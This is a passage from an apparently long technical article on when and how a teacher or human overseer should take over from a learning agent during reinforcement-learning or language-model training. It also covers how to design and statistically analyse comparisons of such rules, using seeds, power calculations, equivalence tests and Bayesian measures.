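| Each turn judged by itself | 34.1 | 35.0% | 45.4 |
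| Control never handed back | 35.7 | 36.1% | 46.9 |
| Full method | 42.8 | 41.2% | 51.0 |

For the smaller model, the single-turn threshold produced between a third and three-fifths of the full method's gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it helped a little in ScienceWorld and did slightly worse than no takeovers in the other two benchmarks. Xia and colleagues used only one seed, and the ALFWorld loss is four of 274 tasks, so these losses could easily be due to chance. The full method's advantage is more convincing because it appears in all six comparisons.

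The exact thresholds mattered much less than the memory. Raising or lowering either threshold by 20 percent changed success rates by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The method also includes a simple hand-written rule that hands control to the large model, regardless of the running total, if the small model takes the same action or receives the same observation three turns in a row. People in the robot-arm study reacted to stalled progress in a similar way. Without the rule, the smaller model's WebShop score fell from 43.5 to 39.8, but its ALFWorld success rate didn't change. A simple rule can therefore be a useful addition to a more complicated trigger.

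*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability instead of a threshold to decide when the large model intervenes. For each word or part of a word in the small model's proposed response, let r be the probability the large model gives it divided by the probability the small model gives it. The disagreement score s is the average of r − 1 − ln r over the response, and the large model replaces the response with probability s/(1 + s).

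If every r is 0.5, the score is 0.19 and the chance of an intervention is 16 percent. The chance rises to 58 percent if every r is 0.1. A small error in the estimate changes the chance of an intervention slightly, but with a fixed threshold it could determine whether the intervention happens. Liu and colleagues report that their method did better than a fixed threshold in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

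Oddly, the score also rises when the large model gives a choice a higher probability than the small one does. An r of 10 adds 6.7 to the average, while an r of 0.1 adds 1.4. This can make an intervention more likely when the small model makes a choice that has a low probability under its own predictions but a high one under the large model's.

Performance depended on both when interventions happened and how the small model learned from them. Liu and colleagues adjust the small model's updates to account for the large model having written the replacement responses. For a 1.7-billion-parameter small model, removing this adjustment lowered the ScienceWorld success rate from 27.5 to 21.5 percent. Switching to a noisier measure of disagreement lowered it to 23.8 percent.

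Both methods need an overseer that can give a probability for every word of a response. A person can't do this, so neither result shows how well these triggers would work with human overseers.

### Intervening too often, too early or for too long

Each intervention during training makes the agent's experience less like what it will face alone. Xue and colleagues give a bound on this effect. The difference between the states visited with and without the teacher is at most:

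β · γ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and here β does weight each step by how much the policies disagree. The difference in visited states can't exceed 2 on this scale. With γ at 0.99 and D at 0.2, the bound on that difference is about 1 when β is 5 percent. Once β passes about 10 percent, the bound exceeds 2 and guarantees nothing.

TS2C subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward on the step before each intervention, to discourage the agent from triggering them. Xue and colleagues found that this penalty was important to the method's performance. TS2C's intervention rate dropped quickly once the agent began driving, while EGPO's stayed high.

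Takeovers can lose their benefit when they last too long. In the language-model results, when the large model never handed back control, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 on WebShop, almost the same as with no takeovers. It presumably saw good solutions but had little practice at continuing after a takeover. The simulated cars in Huang and colleagues' study had a similar problem when their teacher drove to the end of every episode.

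Xue, An and Yan measured the effect of takeover length directly. Their overseers normally kept control for four steps at a time:

| Length of each takeover | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 78 | 117 | 88 |
| 4 steps | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| 10 steps | 31 | 64 | 80 |

Ten-step takeovers lowered the average score on all three robots, by two-thirds on Hopper. The researchers suggest that longer takeovers make the training data less like the agent's own behaviour, and give an imperfect overseer more time to make a mistake that ends the episode. Two-step takeovers worked as well as four-step ones except on Hopper, where they may have been too short to get the robot out of trouble.

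Intervening too early can also deprive the agent of useful experience. If a rule fires at the first sign of disagreement, the agent can't learn whether its plan would have worked or how to correct a small mistake. But waiting can also cause problems. Xia and colleagues point out that a language model's early errors can lead to situations that the larger model guiding it would rarely reach, where that guidance is less reliable. A running total delays the intervention until there is more evidence of trouble, so it suits tasks in which the agent can recover from one bad turn. It would be a poor choice when a car is about to hit a truck, because a single bad action may cause the crash.

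## How should assisted and unassisted agents be compared?

Published comparisons often change more than the intervention rule, as the driving test of AGSA against RLIF did. An experiment is more informative if it changes one part of the rule at a time and trains enough agents to distinguish the effect of that change from chance variation between training runs.

### Six conditions for a driving game

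Suppose an agent plays a driving game in which it earns 1 point for each truck it overtakes. A drive lasts up to five minutes. The agent loses 20 points if it crashes, which also ends the drive. At each decision, a human-intervention rule divides the gap to the truck ahead by the closing speed to get the time to a collision. If that time is under 2 seconds and the agent proposes anything other than braking, the car brakes instead and the agent receives a 1-point penalty.

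This rule can prevent crashes, but it can also block lane changes that would have been safe. Its penalties warn the agent about danger, and its braking slows the car down. Six conditions help to separate these effects:

| Condition | What happens | Explanation ruled out if the full rule scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted agent | No vetoes or penalties | The agent would have done as well by itself |
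| Full rule | The car brakes and the agent gets a penalty | – |
| Penalty only | The agent's action goes through, but it gets a penalty | The warning is enough |
| Blocking only | The car brakes and the agent gets no penalty | Braking is enough |
| Random vetoes | The car brakes at random moments, with a penalty, as often as under the full rule | Any occasional braking would help |
| Overseer alone | A fixed program drives | The overseer does all the work |

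In every training condition, the program stores the action the agent proposed and what followed, so that the conditions don't also differ in what the agent learns from. The experimenter should report the game's score without the penalties, since a penalized agent would otherwise look worse even if it drove equally well.

The Atari study by Saunders and colleagues had a penalty-only baseline, but its reward curves didn't include an unassisted agent. An experiment needs an unassisted agent to test whether assistance beats ordinary learning, and a penalty-only agent to test whether blocking adds anything to the penalty.

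Random vetoes should match the full rule's intervention rate throughout training. That rate usually falls as the agent learns, so a fixed rate would interrupt too rarely at first and too often later. The experimenter can pair each random run with a full-rule run and copy the full-rule run's rate every 10,000 decisions, counting only vetoes that change the agent's action. This control matters because in *UniIntervene++* random takeovers produced most of the gain on two robot tasks.

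An overseer that can only brake can't play on its own, so the experimenter has to give it a default action, such as accelerating whenever the rule allows. A human overseer should play the same drives.

### Testing every agent with the rule on and off

After training, the experimenter freezes each agent and tests it with and without the rule. These invented averages show why both tests are useful:

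| Training | Score without the rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 40 | 52 |
| Full rule | 49 | 55 |
| Penalty only | 46 | 53 |
| Blocking only | 34 | 54 |
| Random vetoes | 38 | 50 |
| Overseer alone | – | 30 |

Switching the rule on for an agent that never trained with it adds 12 points, so comparing only 55 with 40 would wrongly attribute the whole 15-point gain to training with the rule. To check whether these 12 points depend on when the car brakes, the experimenter could also test the unassisted agent with random braking.

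The column without the rule shows the rule's effect on learning. There, the full-rule agents score 49, which is 9 points more than the unassisted ones. The penalty alone gains 6 points and blocking alone loses 6, so the full rule would score 40 if the two effects simply added up. Its higher score implies that the two parts work better together.

The blocking-only agents score almost as high as any other agents while the rule is on, but lowest once it is off. They relied on the rule to brake for them, like the half-cheetah agents in the SAILR experiments that became unsafe without their rule.

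Each test should use episodes the agent did not train on. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) suggests pausing training at intervals and averaging the return over about 20 test episodes. In its tests, the agent usually takes its preferred action instead of exploring at random. This keeps random exploration from lowering the score, but it can also hide accidents the agent would have while exploring.

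### What to hold equal

All agents should train for the same number of decisions. If they trained for the same number of drives, assisted agents would get more practice because the rule prevents crashes that end drives early. The total should include decisions made while the overseer is in control and any experience used to prepare the overseer, such as TS2C's 50,000 steps of driving by the teacher.

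Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Suppose a researcher tries ten thresholds with one training run each, and the threshold makes no difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the ten will be about 15 points above the true average. A researcher who compares that run with a single run of an untuned agent will probably find a large gain that doesn't exist.

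Researchers should choose the intervention threshold on one set of runs, discard those runs, and train new agents with new seeds for the comparison. The unassisted agent should get the same number of tuning attempts, perhaps for its learning rate. The penalty-only agent's penalty should be tuned separately, because the penalty that works best with blocking may be too small to work without it.

Comparisons should also account for human time. If a person spends four hours blocking an agent's actions, a fair alternative might let them spend four hours recording demonstrations or improving the reward function. The total should include time spent watching and labelling as well as intervening.

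### What to record

The return alone can't show why a rule helped. A useful record also includes the number of crashes, the intervention rate and an estimate of how much each veto gained or lost.

In a simulated game, the experimenter can measure the value of a veto directly. At a random sample of vetoes, the program copies the game's state and plays the rest of the drive twice, once after braking and once after the agent's proposed action. The rule stays off for the rest of both runs, so their results estimate the Q-values in the veto formula. Traffic varies, so the program repeats each pair of runs perhaps 20 times and averages the differences. Shoresh and Loewenstein used a similar method for disagreements between their chess players.

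These estimates can be used to check the whole experiment. If the rule vetoes three of a frozen agent's actions per drive and each veto adds 4 points on average, the rule should add about 12 points, which matches the rise from 40 to 52 in the invented results. A large mismatch would suggest an error in the program or an unrepresentative sample of vetoes. Repeating the procedure for actions that the rule allowed would show which mistakes the rule misses.

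### Simulating what would have happened without a person

Except in a game whose state can be copied, nobody can replay the same moment without the intervention. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would have happened without the intervention, using learned models. Their method, iDDQN, trains a simulated car by letting a person steer during some of its practice.

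During an intervention, the car carries out the person's action, but the program stores the agent's proposal as well. The learning update combines the values of the two:

Q_combined = λ · Q(s, human action) + (1 − λ) · Q(s, agent's action)

The program then moves this combined value towards the reward the car received plus the discounted value of what came next. The weight λ sets how much the update depends on the person's action. In the best version, λ started at 1 and fell to 0 over 80,000 steps.

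Sygkounas and colleagues trained the car on residential roads and tested it there and on an unfamiliar coastal road:

| Method | Average reward, residential | Average reward, coastal |
|---|---|---|
| No human input (λ = 0) | 762 | 78 |
| Equal weights (λ = 0.5) | 695 | 82 |
| Full human weight (λ = 1) | 812 | 157 |
| Falling human weight | 859 | 235 |
| Pretraining on demonstrations (DQfD) | 784 | 139 |

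The researchers attribute the poor result with equal weights to conflicts between the two drivers. The update may also have caused it, because it partly credits the agent's proposal for an outcome that the person's steering produced. The published equations also set the person's value to zero when nobody intervenes. If the program does the same, equal weights would distort learning on those steps too.

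To judge the interventions afterwards, the researchers trained two more models. One takes a camera image and an action and predicts the next image and the reward. The other estimates whether the move from one image to the next is a crash. For each intervention, the procedure goes like this:

1. Start from the image at the moment the person intervened, and use the agent's proposed action instead of the person's.
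2. Predict the next image and reward, and check for a crash.
3. Let the agent choose its next action from the predicted image.
4. Continue for four steps and add up the predicted rewards. If a crash occurs, set the total to −1.
5. Compare this total with the reward the car earned under the person's control.

When people intervened, their actions earned more than the models predicted for the agent's actions in a reported 94.2 percent of cases.

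In the illustrated example, the car earned a reward of 2.22 with the person's help and would have earned an estimated 2.04 without it. But the model's reward predictions were off by an average of 0.06 per step on the residential roads and 0.12 on the coastal road. Four average residential errors in the same direction would total 0.24, more than the example's difference of 0.18. The crash predictor was right 93 percent of the time on the residential roads and 83 percent on the coastal road. Errors can also accumulate because each predicted image becomes the input for the next prediction.

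The predictions for the agent's rejected actions couldn't be checked against real outcomes, so the 94.2 percent figure doesn't mean that the interventions were right 94.2 percent of the time. A model that consistently underestimated the agent's rewards would agree with the person even more often. Four steps may also be too few to show the full effect of a steering decision.

The comparison between training methods used two seeds for conditions with human interventions and five for the baselines, and the published spreads measure variation between test drives rather than training runs. Sygkounas and colleagues don't say how many people drove. Interventions came every 20,000 steps, up to five in total, so the results provide little evidence about a rule that intervenes when risk crosses a threshold. The study also had no random-veto or penalty-only condition. The large gain on the coastal road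 is promising, but it could be due to chance in the two runs or to one driver's skill.

### A thousand episodes from one agent

An experimenter comparing training methods has to treat each training run as one observation, because another run of the same method might produce a much better or worse agent. A thousand test drives can measure one agent's average score precisely, but not how well its training method works.

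Suppose the scores of trained agents vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores of one agent's drives vary with a standard deviation of 30. With R runs and E test drives per run, the standard error of the method's average score is:

√(10²/R + 30²/(R × E))

All of these designs use 1,000 drives:

| Trained agents | Drives per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
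| 5 | 200 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.4 |

Treating the 1,000 drives by one agent as independent would give a standard error of about 0.95, less than a tenth of the correct value. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, avoids this mistake by comparing averages for each seed, because 200 test questions don't amount to 200 training runs.

A test that matches episodes between methods still has to account for differences between training runs. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of reinforcement learning tasks about power grids, uses five seeds and 10 to 50 test episodes per seed. Its significance test compares matching pairs of episodes and randomly flips the signs of their differences to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. If the test flips each pair separately, it can show a difference between those five pairs of agents, but not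 between the training methods in general. Flipping all the episodes from a seed together would account for the differences between runs. With five seeds, however, there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

Pooling episodes can also hide how agents differ. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of agent with 50 seeds each. Nobody intervened in the training, but the study reports individual runs unusually well. In one task, a simulated patient starts to recover only after the agent visits a series of gene sites in the right order. Ordinary Q-learning agents, which don't track which sites they have visited, triggered recovery in 42 percent of 2,500 test episodes.

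Few of the agents were close to that average. By the end of training, half of the 50 agents triggered the recovery in most of their episodes, while 16 triggered it in at most 15 percent.

Results can also depend on when training stops. Another kind of agent, a neural network with a short memory, was very unstable. In 39 of its 50 runs, the share of episodes in which it triggered the recovery fell at least once from 90 percent or more to 20 percent or less over the last 20 checkpoints. Corazza and colleagues therefore smoothed each run's scores over several checkpoints. Picking each run's best checkpoint would favour the methods with the most erratic agents.

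### When people are the overseers

Human overseers add another source of variation. If four people each supervise five training runs, the experiment has 20 runs but only four people. A strict overseer may affect all five of their runs in the same way.

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 8 points between overseers and 10 points between runs with the same overseer. If four people supervise five runs each, the standard error of the mean is √(8²/4 + 10²/20), or about 4.6 points. If 20 people supervise one run each, it is √(8²/20 + 10²/20), or about 2.9 points. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking the same few to supervise more runs, although some repeated runs are useful for measuring how much each person's results vary.

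People also get better with practice, so if each person supervises agents under two rules, half should start with one rule and half with the other. The drone study by Islam and colleagues used the same order for everyone.

A written rule always responds in the same way, but its responses still depend on the choices of the person who wrote it. An experiment with one rule therefore shows only what that rule does. To learn how well human-written rules work in general, researchers would need several people to write rules independently.

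### How many training runs?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. At that level, the test should find a difference in at most 5 percent of comparisons where none exists. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to calculate the number of runs needed to reach that power.

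A statistically significant difference between two sets of runs can arise by chance. On a simulated running robot, five runs of an algorithm scored significantly higher than five other runs of the same algorithm (p = 0.031).

Another example starts with a pilot of two algorithms, with five runs each. Their averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference were as large as the one in the pilot, a test with five runs per algorithm would have a 49 percent chance of detecting it, and a test with ten would have an 81 percent chance. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test, which is more suitable when a rule could help or harm, would need about 13 runs per algorithm to reach a similar chance.

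For a two-sided t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, the smallest differences detectable with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level are:

| Runs per condition | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 31 points |
| 5 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 13 points |
| 17 | 1.0 | 10 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 5 points |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The iDDQN study compared two runs with five, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 3 standard deviations or more.

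Simulations in the 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues support these figures. Five runs per condition detected a difference of 2 standard deviations 79 percent of the time, and three runs did so 47 percent of the time. For a difference of half a standard deviation, 50 runs gave 69 percent power and 100 runs gave 94 percent, so 64 runs is a plausible estimate for reaching 80 percent power.

The figures are for independent runs with normally distributed scores and equal variance in both conditions. Welch's t-test doesn't require equal variance, and Colas and colleagues recommend it for reinforcement learning, but it has less power with very few runs. With three runs per condition, it detected a difference of 2 standard deviations in 37 percent of tests, and in 30 percent when scores fell into two groups, as can happen when some runs get stuck.

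A simpler formula gives a good estimate for larger experiments. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs per condition is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

Halving the difference to be detected between two conditions quadruples the number of runs needed. For a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives 16 runs per condition to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 points, and about 99 to detect 2 points.

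The formula underestimates the smallest difference that a small experiment can detect, because it assumes the standard deviation is known. For three runs it gives 2.3 standard deviations, but the correct figure for a t-test is 3.1.

A small pilot can lead researchers to plan too few runs because it can underestimate how much runs vary. In the 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40 percent. For a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, researchers would then plan seven runs when they needed 17. The tutorial recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot. On two of the eight tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 varied much more.

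In the driving game, distinguishing the full rule's 49 points from the penalty-only agents' 46 would take about 176 runs per condition. Detecting the 9 points by which the full rule exceeded the sum of its parts would take about 40 runs in each of four conditions, while detecting a 9-point difference between two conditions would take about 21 runs in each. The four-condition comparison takes more runs per condition because it involves the errors in four averages instead of two.

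Testing many conditions also increases the chance of at least one false positive, to about 23 percent for five independent tests at the 5 percent level. Researchers can choose one main comparison in advance, such as the full rule against the unassisted agent with the rule off, or they can test each of the five at the 1 percent level, which takes about 50 percent more runs.

### When do shared seeds help?

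Researchers can reduce the number of runs by training both agents in each pair from the same seed. If a seed tends to produce good results with and without the rule, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared luck. For n pairs, the variance of the average difference is:

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their scores across seeds. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then takes about 34 pairs when ρ is 0.5 and about nine when ρ is 0.9. Without pairing, it takes 64 independent runs per condition.

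In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a government to set taxes in a simulated economy, with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Results from runs that shared a seed were highly correlated, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the payments lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95 percent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 in a paired analysis and −0.097 to 0.018 in an unpaired one. Sharma suggests that a given seed usually led to the same kind of tax system with or without the payments.

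Pairing does not reduce the variance of the estimated difference if the paired results are uncorrelated, and it increases the variance if they are negatively correlated. With only a few seeds, even a modest positive correlation may not be enough to make pairing useful, because a paired test has fewer degrees of freedom and so requires a larger difference relative to the standard error. By a rough calculation, pairing gives a narrower confidence interval only when the correlation exceeds about 0.3 with five pairs, or about 0.55 with three.

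The 50-seed study by Corazza and colleagues shows that sharing seeds doesn't always make a comparison much more precise. They compared their method, which has to discover the hidden cause of the patient's recovery, with a Q-learning agent that knows the cause from the start. The average difference within seeds was −0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 0.1. Treating the two sets of runs as independent would give an interval of almost the same width. In a second task, about traffic lights, pairing reduced the margin of error from about 0.4 to 0.3 points. These comparisons are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The precision seems to have come mostly from the number of runs and from how little their scores varied.

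An intervention rule can weaken the correlation between paired runs because its first veto changes what the agent experiences afterwards. The two agents may start with identical networks and traffic but soon learn from different drives. Even the same agent may not repeat a run when given the same seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that exact repeatability is often impractical on graphics processors. It suggests a pilot of about ten pairs to measure how much the differences vary, so that researchers can calculate how many pairs they need.

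### Comparing a finished agent with itself

Pairing is much more reliable when the rule applies only to agents that have finished training. The experimenter can freeze an agent and have it play the same drives with the rule on and off. The agent's skill is then identical in both tests, and any drive in which the rule never fires gets the same score both times.

Suppose the rule fires in 10 percent of drives, and scores on individual drives have a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing the assisted and unassisted agents on different sets of 1,000 drives would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference in their mean scores. With the same 1,000 drives for both, 90 percent of the differences are exactly zero, so the standard error falls to about 0.4 points even if a veto makes the rest of a drive completely unpredictable.

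For this to work, the program must generate the traffic from a separate stream of random numbers, so that the agent's choices don't change which trucks appear. The rule must not use random numbers that the agent would otherwise receive. If the agent explores at random, its random choices must also be the same in both runs until the first veto.

A company that plans to use one particular agent can learn what it needs from thousands of paired drives with that agent. But a researcher who claims that the rule helps agents trained in a certain way should test several such agents, measure the on–off difference for each, and treat each agent's average difference as one observation.

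## What does a near-zero difference from a few runs show?

Suppose five agents trained without an intervention rule average 200 points and five trained with it average 205. In both groups, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points. A researcher could describe this near-null result in three ways:

- The experiment did not detect a difference.
- The true difference is smaller than 20 points.
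- The rule has no effect.

The first statement is correct, since it requires only that an ordinary significance test find no significant difference, which happens easily with few runs. The second requires enough runs to rule out differences of 20 points or more in either direction, and ten runs in total are far too few.

No statistical comparison of scores can establish the third, because the true difference could always be too small to detect. Lakens (2017) makes this point in *Equivalence Tests* about psychology, where researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. The one exception among intervention rules is a rule that can never fire on a finished agent. Such a rule has exactly no effect on that agent's play, but we know this from how the rule works.

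### What five runs can rule out

A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain it. Here the standard error of the difference is:

40 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 25.3 points

With five runs per condition, the interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only ten runs. The interval is 5 ± 58, or about −53 to 63 points, so the rule could lower the agents' score by a quarter or raise it by almost a third.

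With the same standard deviation, more runs would narrow the interval like this:

| Runs per condition | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 172 points | ± 117 points |
| 3 | ± 91 | ± 70 |
| 5 | ± 58 | ± 47 |
| 10 | ± 38 | ± 31 |
| 20 | ± 26 | ± 21 |
| 69 | ± 13 | ± 11 |

The first few extra runs help the most. Most experiments in *CRAX* use ten seeds because the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that.

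### Testing whether a difference is small

To show that a difference is small, a researcher first has to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researcher tests one hypothesis that the rule lowers the score by at least the margin, and another that it raises the score by at least that much. If the researcher can reject both at the 5 percent level, the two conditions are statistically equivalent within the margin.

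With a margin of 20 points, the test statistics in the example are:

(5 + 20)/25.3 ≈ 0.99 and (5 − 20)/25.3 ≈ −0.59

The p-values are about 0.18 and 0.28, so neither test succeeds. The 90 percent interval gives the same answer, because both tests succeed exactly when that interval lies entirely within the margin. Here it runs from about −42 to 52, far outside −20 to 20. (The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.)

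The tests would have failed even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval would still have extended 47 points in each direction. With a standard deviation of 40, showing equivalence within 20 points requires at least 23 runs per condition, and 23 are enough only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero.

Lakens gives a formula for the number of runs that would make success likely. For 80 percent power when the true difference is zero:

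n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (40/20)² ≈ 69 runs per condition

An exact calculation gives 70 runs. If the rule really adds 5 points, 69 runs provide only about 68 percent power, because the observed difference will more often be close to the edge of the margin.

The estimate of 69 runs per condition also depends on a standard deviation calculated from only a few runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 77 points, which would mean about 30 to 250 runs per condition. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, suggest planning with a standard deviation towards the top of its plausible range. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the risk of planning too few runs.

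Their work began with a near-null result. They had trained an image model in two ways, with two runs each, and the average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33). In their simulations, two runs per method had only about a 3 percent chance of showing equivalence. Even if the two methods were identical, 80 percent power would take 12 runs each. Testing each model on more images would have helped no more than giving the same agent extra test drives.

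### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision the experiment is meant to inform. If a person has to watch an agent for four hours, the researcher might ask how many extra points would justify the time. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends stating the margin prominently and justifying it. The paper accepts that researchers will choose different margins, but stating the margin lets readers disagree with it.

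When no practical limit is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. With five runs per condition, that would be about 80 points in the example, or 40 percent of the average score, which few people would call negligible.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes it easy to get the desired answer. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a 2026 study of language models, compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction error, or loss. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The study's "generous" margin of 0.05 would make even its negative control equivalent, though the control's loss was clearly lower than that of the best other design, by 0.025 to 0.041.

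Equivalence and difference are separate questions, so an experiment can have four outcomes. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that both tests can succeed, or neither. These invented results all use the 20-point margin:

| 90% interval | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 to 13 | −11 to 15 | Not shown | Yes |
| 19 to 41 | 17 to 43 | Yes | Not shown |
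| 3 to 17 | 2 to 18 | Yes | Yes |
| −42 to 52 | −53 to 63 | Not shown | Not shown |

In the third row, the rule has a real effect that is too small to matter. The last row is the five-run experiment.

Some researchers may only want to know that a rule doesn't lower the score by 20 points or more, for example if the rule exists to prevent crashes. That takes a single one-sided test, and about 50 runs per condition give 80 percent power if the true difference is zero. The five-run experiment fails this test too, because it can't rule out a loss of up to 42 points.

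### A Bayesian alternative

Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the true difference lies within the margin, the range of differences too small to matter. Bayesian researchers call this range the region of practical equivalence. The analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the researcher believes about the difference before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

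*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) recommends reporting how much of the posterior lies inside the region and how much lies on each side. With a prior that favours no particular value, the five-run experiment gives:

| True effect of the rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lowers the score by more than 20 points | 18% |
| Changes it by less than 20 points | 54% |
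| Raises it by more than 20 points | 28% |

*Making 'null effects' informative* describes a rule for yes-or-no decisions proposed by the psychologist John Kruschke and colleagues. The rule uses the 95 percent of values that are most probable under the posterior. If they all lie inside the region, the researcher accepts that the difference is practically zero. If they all lie outside, the researcher rejects that conclusion, and otherwise remains undecided. Here those values run from −53 to 63, so the result is inconclusive.

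*Time for a change* (2016) argues that machine-learning researchers should replace significance tests with Bayesian ones, partly because Bayesian tests can assess whether two algorithms are similar. But with few runs, the result can depend mostly on the prior. Suppose a researcher expects the difference to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The probability of a difference under 20 points is then 68 percent before the experiment and about 79 percent after it.

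Another Bayesian measure, the Bayes factor, compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. *Replication of null results* explains that a value well above 1 is evidence that the effect is absent, while a value near 1 means there is little evidence either way. In the example, the Bayes factor is about 1.3 if the researcher assumes that effects are typically about 20 points, but 4 if the researcher assumes about 100 points, because the data count against very large effects. A Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the assumed effect size.

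### What changed when researchers ran more agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) investigated how much published comparisons of reinforcement learning algorithms depend on small numbers of runs. Nobody intervened in the agents' play, but comparisons involving human-intervention rules face the same statistical problem.

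Agarwal and colleagues' main case study was Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets two to three hours of practice per game. Most published results used three or five runs. The team trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much the results of a typical study could vary.

The median game score, which researchers usually used to summarise performance, proved very unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed closer to 50 to 100 than to the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. When they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the medians could still differ by 20 percent.

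Several published conclusions changed or became doubtful:

- **DER and OTR.** The published scores favoured OTR, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.
- **DER and CURL.** CURL's published score was the best of ten evaluations during training. Scoring DER in the same way put it far above CURL.
- **Longer Atari training.** An algorithm called M-IQN had claimed a better median than a version of Rainbow, an earlier algorithm, but their intervals overlapped strikingly.
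- **Simulated robots.** On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they claimed to improve on.
- **Procgen, a set of 16 games.** One algorithm had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of outperforming another that it had supposedly improved on.

In the same study, an algorithm called SPR was not significantly better than DER with 5 to 15 runs, but the improvement became significant with more runs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reporting "no improvement" would therefore have been wrong.

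They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, so the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the middle 130. A single game with extreme scores can't dominate the result, and detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs than with the median.

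Fixing the seeds did little to make runs repeatable. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with each of 100 seeds, the correlation between the two sets of scores was small. They attribute this to graphics processors, which don't always do calculations in exactly the same way. Pairing runs by seed, as Sharma did with the tax simulations, would therefore help little with agents like these. In the five-run example, a correlation of only 0.1 would make the 95 percent interval wider with pairing, at about ±67 points, than without it, at ±58.

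### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Agarwal and colleagues calculated their intervals with the bootstrap. A program draws runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, and averages their results. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the averages. The method works for almost any measure of performance, but a handful of runs may not represent the full range of possible results.

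With three runs and one task, the program has a 1/27 chance, or 3.7 percent, of drawing the lowest score all three times. That is more than the 2.5 percent cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the 95 percent interval contains the true average only 75 percent of the time.

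In the five-run example, a bootstrap interval would run from roughly −39 to 49, about a quarter narrower than the interval from −53 to 63.

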